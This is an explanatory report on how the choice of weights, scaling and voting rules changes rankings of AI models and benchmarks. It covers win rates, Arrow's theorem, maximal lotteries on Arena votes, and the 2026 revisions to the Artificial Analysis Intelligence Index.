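The same draws show which priorities favour each system. Averaging all the weights that put A first gives 66% on capability, 14% on safety and 20% on cost-efficiency. For B the averages are 37%, 34% and 29%, which is close to equal weights, and for C they are 12%, 44% and 44%. Users whose priorities resemble one of these profiles may learn more from it than from the shares.

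C ranks first most often, but B ranks above C in 56% of the triangle and above A in 74%. C does very well or fairly badly, depending on the weights, while B is always first or second. The evaluator must still decide whether to reward first places or wins over each rival.

The simulation can vary scores as well as weights. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) describes a later version of the method that represents uncertain scores by probability distributions. The shares then reflect both measurement error and disagreement about priorities. To judge whether more testing would help, an evaluator can also run the simulation with the scores fixed.

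### Why the shares are not probabilities of being best

C's 44% is the share of possible priorities under which C ranks first. It is the probability that C is the best system only for someone whose priorities really came from the random draw. Someone who gives capability a weight of 30% and splits the rest equally, for example, should choose B, and that choice doesn't depend on chance.

The shares also depend on how the evaluator draws the weights. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) note in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* that many studies use a uniform distribution when no information about preferences is available. A uniform distribution can be defined in several ways, and each row below gives the share of first places under a different assumption.

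| How the evaluator draws the weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all possible weights | 26% | 31% | 44% |
| Each weight separately between 0 and 1, then divided by their sum | 18% | 49% | 33% |
| Evenly, after min-max rescaling of the scores | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Evenly, with capability split into two tests with identical scores | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Evenly, from weights in the order capability, safety, cost-efficiency | 64% | 36% | 0% |

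Any of the three systems can have the largest share. Drawing each weight separately makes very unequal weights rarer, which favours B, the all-rounder. Splitting capability into two criteria counts it twice and nearly doubles A's share. Punkka shows more generally that results based on the size of a region of weights can depend on normalisation. An evaluator who publishes such shares should therefore also publish the scale of the scores and the distribution of the weights.

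Information about the user's preferences makes the distribution less arbitrary. A user who is certain they prefer B to C rules out capability weights below 25%. B then leads in 54% of the remaining region and A in 46%. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate the distribution from a decision maker's comparisons between options. They find one set of weights that fits the comparisons, then give sampled weights less probability the further they are from that set.

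Even with a well-chosen distribution, shares of first places don't measure how much a user would lose by choosing the wrong system. If only capability matters, C trails the leader by 30 points. B has a smaller share of first places than C, but it trails the leader by at most 15 points under any weights.

### Best and worst attainable ranks

An evaluator can avoid choosing a distribution by reporting only the best and worst place each system can take. Over all possible weights, A can finish anywhere from first to third, B first or second, C anywhere from first to fourth, and D third or fourth. Min-max scaling changes which weights produce a given ranking, but the same rankings remain possible, so these ranges don't change.

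Checking corners, as the running-average test does, is not enough to find these ranges. B is second when any single criterion takes all the weight, and comes first only when the weights are mixed. To find a system's best rank, the evaluator has to find the weights under which the fewest other systems score higher. Punkka turned this search into an optimisation problem that a computer can solve for hundreds of options, and used it to test the sensitivity of university rankings.

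Rank ranges are especially useful for shortlists. Someone choosing two of the four systems for further testing can include B and exclude D without discussing weights, which matter only for the choice between A and C. If the users also agree to rank capability first, safety second and cost-efficiency third, C can no longer finish first, but the ranges for A, B and D stay the same.

Such ranges can make a ranking look less stable than it is, because a place that a system takes only under extreme weights counts as much as one it takes under nearly all weights. C's range extends to fourth, although it finishes there in only 10% of the triangle. Tighter limits on the weights can narrow the ranges, if the users can agree on them. For example, if no criterion can count for more than half, C can't finish below third.

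### Which choice matters most

Weights are only one of the choices behind a ranking. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed testing the reliability of country rankings with two techniques. Uncertainty analysis varies the choices and records how much the results change. Sensitivity analysis then divides this variation among the choices that caused it.

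In the variance-based form of sensitivity analysis, the share due to one choice is

share = Var(E[rank | choice]) / Var(rank).

For each option, the system's rank is averaged over all the other choices, and the numerator is the variance of those averages. Paruolo and colleagues measure effective weight with the same kind of ratio, but for the variation in totals across systems.

Suppose we can't decide between equal and reciprocal weights, or between an ordinary average and a geometric mean, and treat the four combinations as equally likely. A's place is then:

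| Weights | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Mean place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal, capability first | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The variance of A's four places is 0.6875. The mean places for the two sets of weights, 3 and 1.5, have a variance of 0.5625, so the choice of weights accounts for 82% of the variance in A's place. The mean place is 2 with the ordinary average and 2.5 with the geometric mean, so the type of average accounts for 9%. The remaining 9% comes from the interaction between the two choices, because the type of average affects A's place only when the weights are reciprocal. An evaluator who started from equal weights and the ordinary average and varied one choice at a time would conclude that the type of average made no difference to A.

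The answer can differ for each system. B is second with reciprocal weights and an ordinary average and first otherwise, so the weights, the type of average and their interaction each account for a third of the variation in its rank. The shares also depend on which options the evaluator includes. If we replaced reciprocal weights with rank-order-centroid weights, A would come first under both types of average, and the weights would account for all the variation in its rank. The builders of an index can use the analysis to decide which argument to settle first, provided they agree on which options are reasonable.

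### A country ranking without fixed weights

Campello and colleagues also tested what happens to the Global AI Index without fixed weights. In the 2023 edition, Tortoise gave research 26%, commercial ventures 24%, talent 15%, development 14%, infrastructure 11%, operating environment 6% and government strategy 4%. These weights partly reflect gaps in the data, because Tortoise reduced the weight of indicators with many missing values.

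Canada and South Korea, ranked fifth and sixth, swapped places when one percentage point of weight moved from operating environment to infrastructure. Campello and colleagues take this as evidence that the index is vulnerable to small changes in its weights. It also shows that the two countries had nearly equal scores, so their original order meant little.

For the main test, Campello and colleagues drew the seven weights at random many times and ranked the 62 countries with each draw. They then put one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws. In one version the weights could take any order, and in another they had to keep Tortoise's order of importance. With ordinary weighted sums, the top ten were:

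| Place | Published index | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | United States | United States |
| 2 | China | China | China |
| 3 | Singapore | Singapore | Singapore |
| 4 | United Kingdom | South Korea | United Kingdom |
| 5 | Canada | Germany | Israel |
| 6 | South Korea | Canada | Switzerland |
| 7 | Israel | United Kingdom | Canada |
| 8 | Germany | Finland | Germany |
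| 9 | Switzerland | Japan | South Korea |
| 10 | Finland | Netherlands | Netherlands |

The top three are stable, and the United Kingdom stays fourth as long as the weights follow Tortoise's order. Canada's position depends more on the method. With that order, it is seventh under weighted sums but sixth or ninth under the Choquet integral, depending on the version. Across all 62 countries, the weighted-sum ranking places about 30% of pairs in a different order from the published index when the weights can take any order, and 26% when they keep Tortoise's. Only 45 of the 1,891 pairs are within the top ten, so most of the differences involve at least one country outside it.

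Campello and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce subjectivity, but with unrestricted weights it amounts to weighting the criteria equally, which is also a value judgement. They drew each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. Each draw has an equally likely mirror image in which each weight u becomes 1 − u. Country X's weighted leads over country Y in the two draws add up to its lead when every criterion has a weight of 1. If X is ahead under equal weights, it must therefore be ahead in at least one draw of each mirror pair, and it wins more than half of all draws. Apart from sampling noise, the "random weights" column is the equal-weights ranking. The United Kingdom's fall to seventh shows how much it gains from Tortoise's emphasis on certain criteria.

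The version that keeps Tortoise's order of criteria more plausibly reduces subjectivity, because it uses the publisher's order but not its exact weights. However, the United Kingdom's fourth place is less surprising than it looks, because Tortoise's weights are fairly typical of those that follow its order. They are close to the rank-sum weights for seven criteria, which are 25%, 21%, 18%, 14%, 11%, 7% and 4%.

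Campello and colleagues also conclude that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's published one. With unrestricted weights, the median share of pairs ordered differently from the simulated rankings was about 10% for theirs and 25% for Tortoise's. But they built their rankings from the same simulations. If a ranking orders every pair the way most of the simulated rankings do, no other ranking can differ from them on fewer pairs on average, so Tortoise's could not have done better in this comparison. A fairer test would use weights from another source, such as a survey of the index's readers.

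The study varied the weights and the treatment of overlapping criteria, but took Tortoise's choice of criteria, data and normalisation as given. Splitting research into two criteria, for example, could have changed the ranking again.

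## Counting wins instead of averaging scores

A weighted average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and therefore on the scale the evaluator chooses for each criterion. Like strict priority, several other methods use only the order of the systems on each criterion, but they let every criterion count.

### Mean win rate and the Borda count

To calculate mean win rate, the evaluator finds the share of the other systems that a system beats on each criterion, then averages these shares. With weights, the formula is

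W = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where s₁ to sₙ are the shares on the n criteria. If a tied score counts as half a win, equal weights give these results for the four-system example:

| System | Capability | Safety | Cost-efficiency | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| B | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| D | 33% | 0% | 17% | 17% |

The Borda count, which dates from 1781, gives a system one point for each rival it beats on each criterion. B and C have 6 points each, A has 4.5 and D has 1.5. Dividing a system's points by its number of comparisons gives its mean win rate, so the two methods always produce the same ranking. Gordienko and colleagues note that MTEB, a benchmark for models that convert text into numbers for tasks such as search, uses the Borda count.

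Mean win rate is best known from HELM, a family of leaderboards run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The family includes HELM Classic, HELM Lite and specialised leaderboards for areas such as safety, according to CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025). *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) describes win rate as the ranking rule for HELM and for HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. But CRFM names the leading model on its newer Arabic HELM leaderboard by mean score.

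### Averaging over every order of priority

Mean win rate has a close connection with strict priority. If no two systems tie on any criterion, a system's mean win rate under equal weights is its average standing over all possible lexicographic orders. The proof has three steps:

1. Without ties, the first criterion in an order determines the whole ranking.
2. Each of the n criteria comes first in 1/n of the orders. A system's average place over all the orders is therefore the average of its places on the individual criteria. Call this r.
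3. A system in place k among m systems beats m − k of the other m − 1. Averaging over the criteria gives a mean win rate of (m − r)/(m − 1), which is the average place rescaled so that first is 1 and last is 0.

If people can't agree on which criterion comes first and decide to average over every order, they end up with the mean win rate. The same argument works for unequal weights if each weight is the probability that its criterion comes first.

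The equality does not hold when systems tie on a criterion. A ranks above D in all six orders of the example, but mean win rate counts their tie on cost-efficiency as only half a win for A. A's average standing over the orders is 56%, compared with a mean win rate of 50%.

### How a weak system can change the winner

If we remove D from the example, C leads with a win rate of 67% and B falls to 50%. If we instead add an identical copy of D, B leads with 75% and C stays at 67%. B's and C's scores are the same in both cases.

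C beats B on two of the three criteria, and both beat A on two. But B beats D on all three, while C beats it on only two. With k copies of D in the table, B has 3 + 3k wins and C has 4 + 2k, so C leads without D, they tie with one copy, and B leads with two or more. Min-max scaling can cause similar reversals, but under that method an extra copy of D would have no effect because it would not change any column's range.

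Economists call D an irrelevant alternative because its performance seems to have no bearing on whether B is better than C. A developer could exploit the effect by submitting weak variants of its models that lose to its best system on more criteria than they lose to a rival's best system.

Including D also changes the weights under which B wins. With D in the table and equal weights on safety and cost-efficiency, B leads when capability has a weight between 33% and 56%. Without D, B can never lead alone, because its mean win rate is 50% under any weights. A's mean win rate equals the weight on capability and C's equals the remaining weight, so one of them always has at least 50%.

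A defender of the method could reply that the other systems provide useful information. If 40 models rank between two systems on a coding test, the gap between those two is probably larger than if they ranked next to each other. This argument is reasonable for a large and varied table, but much weaker when one developer has submitted ten versions of the same model.

### Pairwise majority and Kemeny consensus

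Pairwise majority compares two systems at a time. X beats Y if the criteria on which X is better have more total weight than those on which Y is better. No third system affects the comparison, so adding copies of D can't change the result between B and C.

In the example, equal weights give the ranking C, B, A, D, because C beats each rival on two criteria. If capability has more than half the weight, it decides every comparison, and the ranking becomes A, B, D, C. B does not come first under either set of weights, although it has the highest average.

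The weakness of pairwise majority is that it can produce cycles. Zhang and Hardt give a small example with three models, here called F, G and H, and nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| 4 | F, G, H |
| 3 | G, H, F |
| 2 | H, F, G |

F beats G on six tasks, G beats H on seven, and H beats F on five. Whichever model we rank first, another beats it.

Gordienko and colleagues found a similar cycle in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Counting wins ignores the size of each difference, so GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by being 0.08 seconds faster and giving answers that were 0.17 bytes shorter on average, even though it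 answered only 40% of questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 65%.

Kemeny consensus resolves cycles by choosing the ranking that contradicts the criteria as little as possible. For each pair in a possible ranking, the evaluator adds up the weights of the criteria that put the pair in the opposite order. In the nine-task example, the ranking F, G, H contradicts three tasks on F and G, two on G and H, and five on F and H, for a total of ten contradictions. The next best ranking, G, H, F, has twelve. Kemeny consensus therefore selects F, G, H, which overrides only the narrowest majority, the one for H over F.

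If the majorities form no cycle, Kemeny consensus gives the same ranking as pairwise majority. If they do, the order of two systems can depend on whether a third is included. F ranked first and H last when G was included, but removing G would put H above F, because H beats F on five tasks and loses on four.

Kemeny consensus is also hard to compute for long lists. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) leaves it out of its set of rules because the problem is NP-hard, and notes that people often use the Borda count as an approximation. For four systems, though, there are only 24 rankings to check.

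### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method based only on the order of the systems on each criterion has a defect of this kind. With at least three systems and two criteria, no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- **Any input:** The method works for every possible combination of orders.
- **A consistent ranking:** The result covers every pair and contains no cycles.
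- **Agreement:** If X is better than Y on every criterion, X ranks above Y.
- **No dictator:** No single criterion decides every pair it separates, regardless of the others.
- **Independence:** The order of X and Y depends only on which of them is better on each criterion, and not on how either compares with a third system.

Each of the methods discussed so far that use only the order fails at least one condition:

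| Method | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate and the Borda count | Independence |
| Kemeny consensus | Independence |
| Pairwise majority | A consistent ranking |
| Strict priority | No dictator |

The theorem does not apply to averages of numerical scores that are comparable across criteria, because an average uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. An average on a fixed scale always gives a consistent ranking, respects dominance and keeps two systems in the same order no matter which others are in the table. However, the evaluator has to justify the scale. Zhang and Hardt point out that even when tasks have similar scales, progress may be easier on one than on another, and an average rewards progress on the easier task more.

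The theorem shows only that every method based on orders breaks a condition for at least one combination of orders, not that it does so for every table. How often this happens with real benchmarks is an empirical question.

### Diverse benchmarks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks that rank models by average score and eleven that use win rates. They measured how much the tasks in each benchmark disagree with

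diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of models. To find S, they added up each model's ranks over all the tasks and then summed the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Diversity is 0 if every task puts the models in the same order, and close to 1 if the orders are random. The four-system example has a diversity of 0.7.

For the win-rate benchmarks, the researchers first ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched for the group of weaker models whose addition would change this ranking most. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model moved by half the length of the list or more. On a HEIM benchmark that scores the beauty of images automatically, 40% of the pairs of leading models changed order. These are worst-case results, and ordinary additions to a leaderboard would usually have a smaller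 effect.

For the benchmarks based on averages, they simulated replacing some correct answers with random ones, by different amounts in each task. They call this change irrelevant because it keeps the models in the same order on each task, but it also shrinks the gaps between them. If 90% of a task's answers are random, the task has a tenth of its original influence on the average. The test therefore amounts to changing the weights, and in the main experiment a task could lose about 99% of its weight, which few evaluators would call irrelevant.

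| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard changed order, and one model moved about 45 places among the top 100. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. Zhang and Hardt attribute the weaker correlation for win rates partly to missing scores that they had to estimate.

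These results describe leaderboards from 2024 and earlier, but later work suggests that the problem can arise without an extreme test. In 2026, Gordienko and colleagues used the Borda count to rank the 15 most accurate models in each MMLU subject by accuracy, speed and answer length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair of the original 15 changed places. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus.

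We should largely expect diverse benchmarks to be less stable. If one model beats another on every task, no change of weights can reverse their order, so reweighting can change the order only when the tasks rank the two models differently. Repeating one task many times would make a benchmark more stable, but it would then measure less. An evaluator who needs to cover different abilities would do better to keep the diverse tasks and give the ranking less importance.

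### Different voting rules, different winners

Rofin and colleagues applied eight voting rules to three benchmarks. Besides the Borda count, they used:

- **Plurality:** The winner leads on the most criteria.
- **Dowdall:** A first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third place 1/3, and so on.
- **Threshold:** The winner comes last on the fewest criteria, with further rounds to break ties.
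- **Baldwin:** The system with the lowest Borda score drops out, and the evaluator recalculates until one remains.
- **Condorcet:** The winner must beat every other system by pairwise majority, so there may be none.
- **Copeland:** A system's score is the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it.
- **Minimax:** The winner is the system whose worst majority defeat is smallest.

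In the four-system example, C wins under plurality because it leads on two criteria, and B wins under the threshold rule because it is never last. Rofin and colleagues give their own example, with four systems and five tasks, in which plurality, the Borda count and the threshold rule each produce a different winner. The plurality winner comes last on three of the tasks.

The choice of rule also affected whether models ranked above people. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the human baseline was fourth by average score, but first under plurality, Dowdall and Copeland, and tied for first under minimax. Of the eight rules, only the Borda count gave the same sole winner as the average. On the older GLUE benchmark, the human baseline rose from 15th to second under plurality and Dowdall, because people had the best results on several tasks. Headlines at the time about models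 surpassing humans on these tests therefore depended partly on averaging.

Some of the paper's other figures may be unreliable. It reports a Kendall's tau of only 0.24 between the average and Borda count rankings on SuperGLUE. But it also reports that the two rankings agree on which five of the 22 systems are best and which seven are worst, which would make tau at least 0.34 even if they disagreed completely on everything else.

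Rofin and colleagues also measured how often irrelevant alternatives mattered. They started with two random systems from GLUE, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. Over 50 runs, it changed an average of 8.0 times under the Borda count, 9.1 under Dowdall and 2.8 under Copeland. It never changed when scores were averaged. Minimax was nearly as stable as Copeland, with an average of 2.9 changes, but left many systems tied.

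In another test, they ranked seven small models on three groups of criteria, weighting performance at 40%, efficiency at 30% and fairness at 30%. DeBERTa had the best average performance. Applying the Borda count to all the criteria at once put DistilBERT first. With the same weights, ranking the models within each group and then combining the three rankings put ALBERT first. An evaluator who reports weights for a voting rule should therefore also report at which stage the weights are applied.

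### When the criteria agree enough

Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions under which pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking. In Arrow's terms, they drop the requirement that a method work for every possible combination of orders.

The best known of these conditions is single-peakedness. The criteria meet it if we can arrange the systems along a line so that each criterion ranks one system highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Ordering the systems by model size could work if efficiency is highest for small models and accuracy peaks at a larger size. The four-system example meets the condition with the order C, B, A, D if we break the tie between A and D on cost-efficiency in favour of A. Capability then peaks at A, and the other two criteria peak at C.

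This prevents cycles because a cycle among three systems requires each of them to come last of the three on at least one criterion. For any three systems on the line, the middle one can't come last, because moving away from a criterion's peak reaches the middle system before one of the outer two.

A second condition, group separability, requires that any set of systems can be split into two parts so that each criterion ranks every system in one part above every system in the other. This can happen when some systems are weaker than the others on everything. The third condition requires that any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of systems. The first two conditions guarantee a consistent ranking only with an odd number of criteria, because an even number can produce ties.

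The main test used HELM's MMLU results and paired 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 combinations of three to six metrics. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 41% of the pairings, and at least one of the three conditions did for 46.5%. Single-peakedness held in every subject for 99% of the pairings that used only accuracy metrics, which are four variants of the same measure, but for only 33% of those that included speed or answer length.

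Pairwise majority can also give a consistent ranking when none of the conditions holds, as the results for three benchmarks show. PMLB and OpenML compare conventional machine-learning methods rather than language models.

| Benchmark and metrics | At least one condition holds | Consistent majority ranking | One system beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU: accuracy, speed, answer length | 65% | 81% | 84% |
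| PMLB: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML: accuracy, training time, test time | 5% | 50% | 76% |

Most of the model sets in the MMLU test were small, and small sets rarely produce cycles. With three models and three metrics, 98% of the MMLU rankings were consistent, but random orders would have given 94%. The evidence is stronger for nine models and three metrics, where 80% were consistent, compared with 14% for random orders. The share of consistent rankings fell as the sets grew, and public leaderboards often have far more than nine models.

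Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the conditions first and, if they fail, checking the majority results directly. If there is no consistent ranking, an evaluator can look for one system that beats all the others. If there is none, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it, and let users choose from it according to their priorities. On OpenML, this leaves only one of the 80 datasets without a ranking, a winner or a shortlist.

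The evaluator can give a metric more weight by counting its ranking several times, which preserves the first two conditions. But a small increase in weight may not change the result. If three metrics have weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, they get four, three and three votes, and any two still outvote the third, as they do under equal weights.

A consistent ranking can still be fragile, because a tiny lead counts as a full win. Gordienko and colleagues tested the MMLU rankings that were consistent on accuracy, speed and answer length. Changes of up to 5% in the models' running times could alter the order of 19% of these rankings and change the winner in 8%.

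### When the judges disagree

Leaderboards based on votes, such as Arena, commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength score. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues object that this forces voters' disagreements into one order. An AI model that wins a majority against every rival may not come first, and adding a copy of a model can change the order of the others.

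They start from an alternative called a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability instead of a place. For models i and j, let M(i, j) be the share of votes for i minus the share for j. If we draw a model at random using probabilities p₁ to pₘ, its expected margin against j is

p₁M(1, j) + p₂M(2, j) + … + pₘM(m, j).

A maximal lottery makes the lowest of these margins as high as possible. The lowest margin is then zero, so no rival has an expected win rate above 50% against the lottery. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the probability. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the nine tasks in Zhang and Hardt's example are the voters, F gets 5/9, G gets 1/9 and H gets 3/9. Adding a copy of a model only splits that model's probability.

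However, a maximal lottery can change abruptly when the mix of voters shifts slightly. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking voters agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, by the same margin. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 gets all the probability. If 49% do, models 1 and 3 get 49.5% each and model 2 gets 1%.

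Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lowest expected margin over a range of possible voter mixes. If any mix is possible in the example, the robust lottery gives model 1 two thirds of the probability and model 2 one third. This lottery wins at least 40% of the time against any rival in either group, whereas model 1 alone would win 20% of the time against model 3 among Spanish speakers.

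They tested the method on votes from Arena, grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery gave it 36%, with 30% for DeepSeek R1, 27% for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, more cautious lotteries raised the win rate for the worst-served language groups and lowered it modestly for the best-served ones. The results were similar for a second dataset that grouped voters by ethnicity.

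An evaluator who uses a robust lottery still has to set priorities by deciding which groups to separate and how far their shares may vary. In the most cautious version, a language with few votes can matter as much as English. The lottery also produces a set of models with probabilities, which suits a service that can send requests to several models but is less useful to a buyer who has to choose one.

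## How far capability rankings have moved

A ranking of AI capability can change because developers release better models or because its publisher changes the tests, grading or weights. Rankings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changed repeatedly for both reasons in 2026.

| Version | Agents | Coding | Science | General | Some leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | GPT-5.2 50, Claude Opus 4.5 49 |
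| 4.1, June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | Claude Fable 5 60, Claude Opus 4.8 56 |
| 4.1.1, on 3 September | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% | Claude Fable 5.1 66, GPT-6 Astra 61 |
| 4.2, 4 September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Claude Fable 5.1 first, GPT-6 Astra second |
| 4.3, 7 September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Claude Fable 5.1 53, GPT-6 Astra 53 |
| 5.0, 27 October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Claude Opus 5.5 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 |
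| 5.0.1, November | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Claude Fable 5.2 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 |

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis benchmark are not comparable. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that top models scored at most 50 points in version 4.0, compared with 73 in the previous version. Category weights are also hard to compare, because Artificial Analysis moves tests between categories. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, counted under science until version 4.3, but its successor, HLE-Diamond, counts under general knowledge. GDP.pdf moved from general knowledge to knowledge work, the new name for the agents category. Science had a weight of 25% in both January and October, but it was based on quite different tests.

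### GPT-6 Astra's rise in September

On 3 September, version 4.1.1 gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, according to the company's original statement, which Willison quoted that day. In version 4.2, released the next day, Astra was second, four points ahead of Sol. Three days later, version 4.3 put Astra level with Fable 5.1, six points above Sol and five above Muse Spark 1.3. Scores fell between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, but Astra lost only 8 points, while Fable 5.1 lost 13 and Sol 14.

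Version 4.2 changed the tests, the grading and the weights at once. The starting point was the set of weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) had published in June, and version 4.2 moved about a third of the total weight (34 percentage points). Two new tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, received 25 of those points. Most of the weight came from four older tests:

- GDPval-AA, a test of office work, fell from 20% to 10%.
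- τ³-Banking, a test of customer-service agents, fell from 14% to 5%.
- Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 16% to 10%.
- GPQA Diamond, which had counted for 6%, left the index.

The company also corrected answer keys in a test of long-document reasoning, adjusted the Elo scales, and raised a time limit in a coding test from 60 to 300 seconds so that slow but correct code would no longer fail. To isolate the effect of the weights, it would have to apply the old and new weights to the same scores.

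Version 4.3 is easier to analyse because the category weights stayed the same. Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with version 4.0 and τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, keeping the weights at 10% and 5%. It also changed how it sends large page images to models in GDP.pdf. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%. At a 10% weight, that 7.1-point gap gives Astra a 0.71-point advantage on the index. How much the replacement helped Astra also depends on the two models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

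GDP.pdf had a similar effect in version 4.2, when Astra passed 33.2% of tasks and Fable 5.1 passed 26.2%, a difference worth 0.7 index points. AA-Briefcase had the opposite effect, because Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on it. Fable 5.1 therefore lost its five-point lead through several small changes, some of which partly cancelled out, rather than because of any single test.

The comparison with Sol is clearer, because Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the gaps on most of the tests. The last column below is this report's calculation from those gaps, not Artificial Analysis' breakdown. It assumes that both Elo ratings use the conversion for AA-Briefcase.

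| Test in version 4.3 | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 41 points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19.2 points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about 8.5 points | 0.4 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 points | 0.4 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | about −45 Elo | −0.2 |

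These gaps add up to 5.7 points, close to the reported lead of 6, so the remaining tests can have made little net difference. The largest contribution comes from hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer and has one of the smallest weights. Sol's rate was 92%, compared with 51% for Astra.

The hallucination gap was already worth 1.6 points in version 4.1.1, where the test counted for 4%. Since the two models tied in that version, Sol must have made up the difference on other tests, probably including some that the company then cut back or replaced, such as τ³-Banking.

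The change of terminal test also affected the Coding Agent Index, which tests models inside coding tools. Astra led Sol in that index by two points on 3 September and by seven points by 9 September. Artificial Analysis attributed the larger lead to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a test of questions about code.

### The company's reasons, and an objection

Artificial Analysis said it made version 4.2 mainly because it wanted tasks closer to real work, considered GPQA Diamond saturated, and wanted more private test sets, which developers can't train on. Private or held-out material rose from 20% of the weight to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. The company said it had been planning parts of version 5 for months and had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" during recent model launches. It then decided the field was moving too fast to wait.

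Some users suspected a different motive. They found it implausible that Astra was no better than Sol, and thought the company had rushed out new versions to match what people expected. Some agreed that the old index was wrong but still considered it unscientific to adjust an index to fit expectations.

Version 4.2 appeared a day after Astra's launch, when Astra's scores were already known, which gives this suspicion some support. But the changes also fit the company's stated plan. Version 5 kept all four tests introduced in the September updates, and it ranked an Anthropic model first. Outsiders can't tell how much the early results influenced the timing. A publisher can reduce such doubt by announcing new weights before a major launch, or by publishing results under both versions for a while.

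The company instead rewrote its launch article, which is now dated 9 September and reports the tie for first place. Someone who reads only the current article would not learn that Astra had initially tied with Sol. Raschka is more careful in his gallery of model architectures, which keeps the old and new scores in separate fields and lets readers sort by either. His figures also show another drawback of a new version. On 2 November, six days after the release of version 5, only 15 of the gallery's 87 models with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 total.

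### Version 5 and the latest rankings

When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The new tests widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose developer publishes or plans to publish its parameters) from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12. Open-weights models did especially poorly on two of the new tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

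A model's reasoning effort setting can matter even more than the choice of tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. A ranking based on maximum effort is therefore of little use to a buyer who can only afford the low setting. Effort also matters more in Version 5, where the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest settings is 20 points, up from 10.

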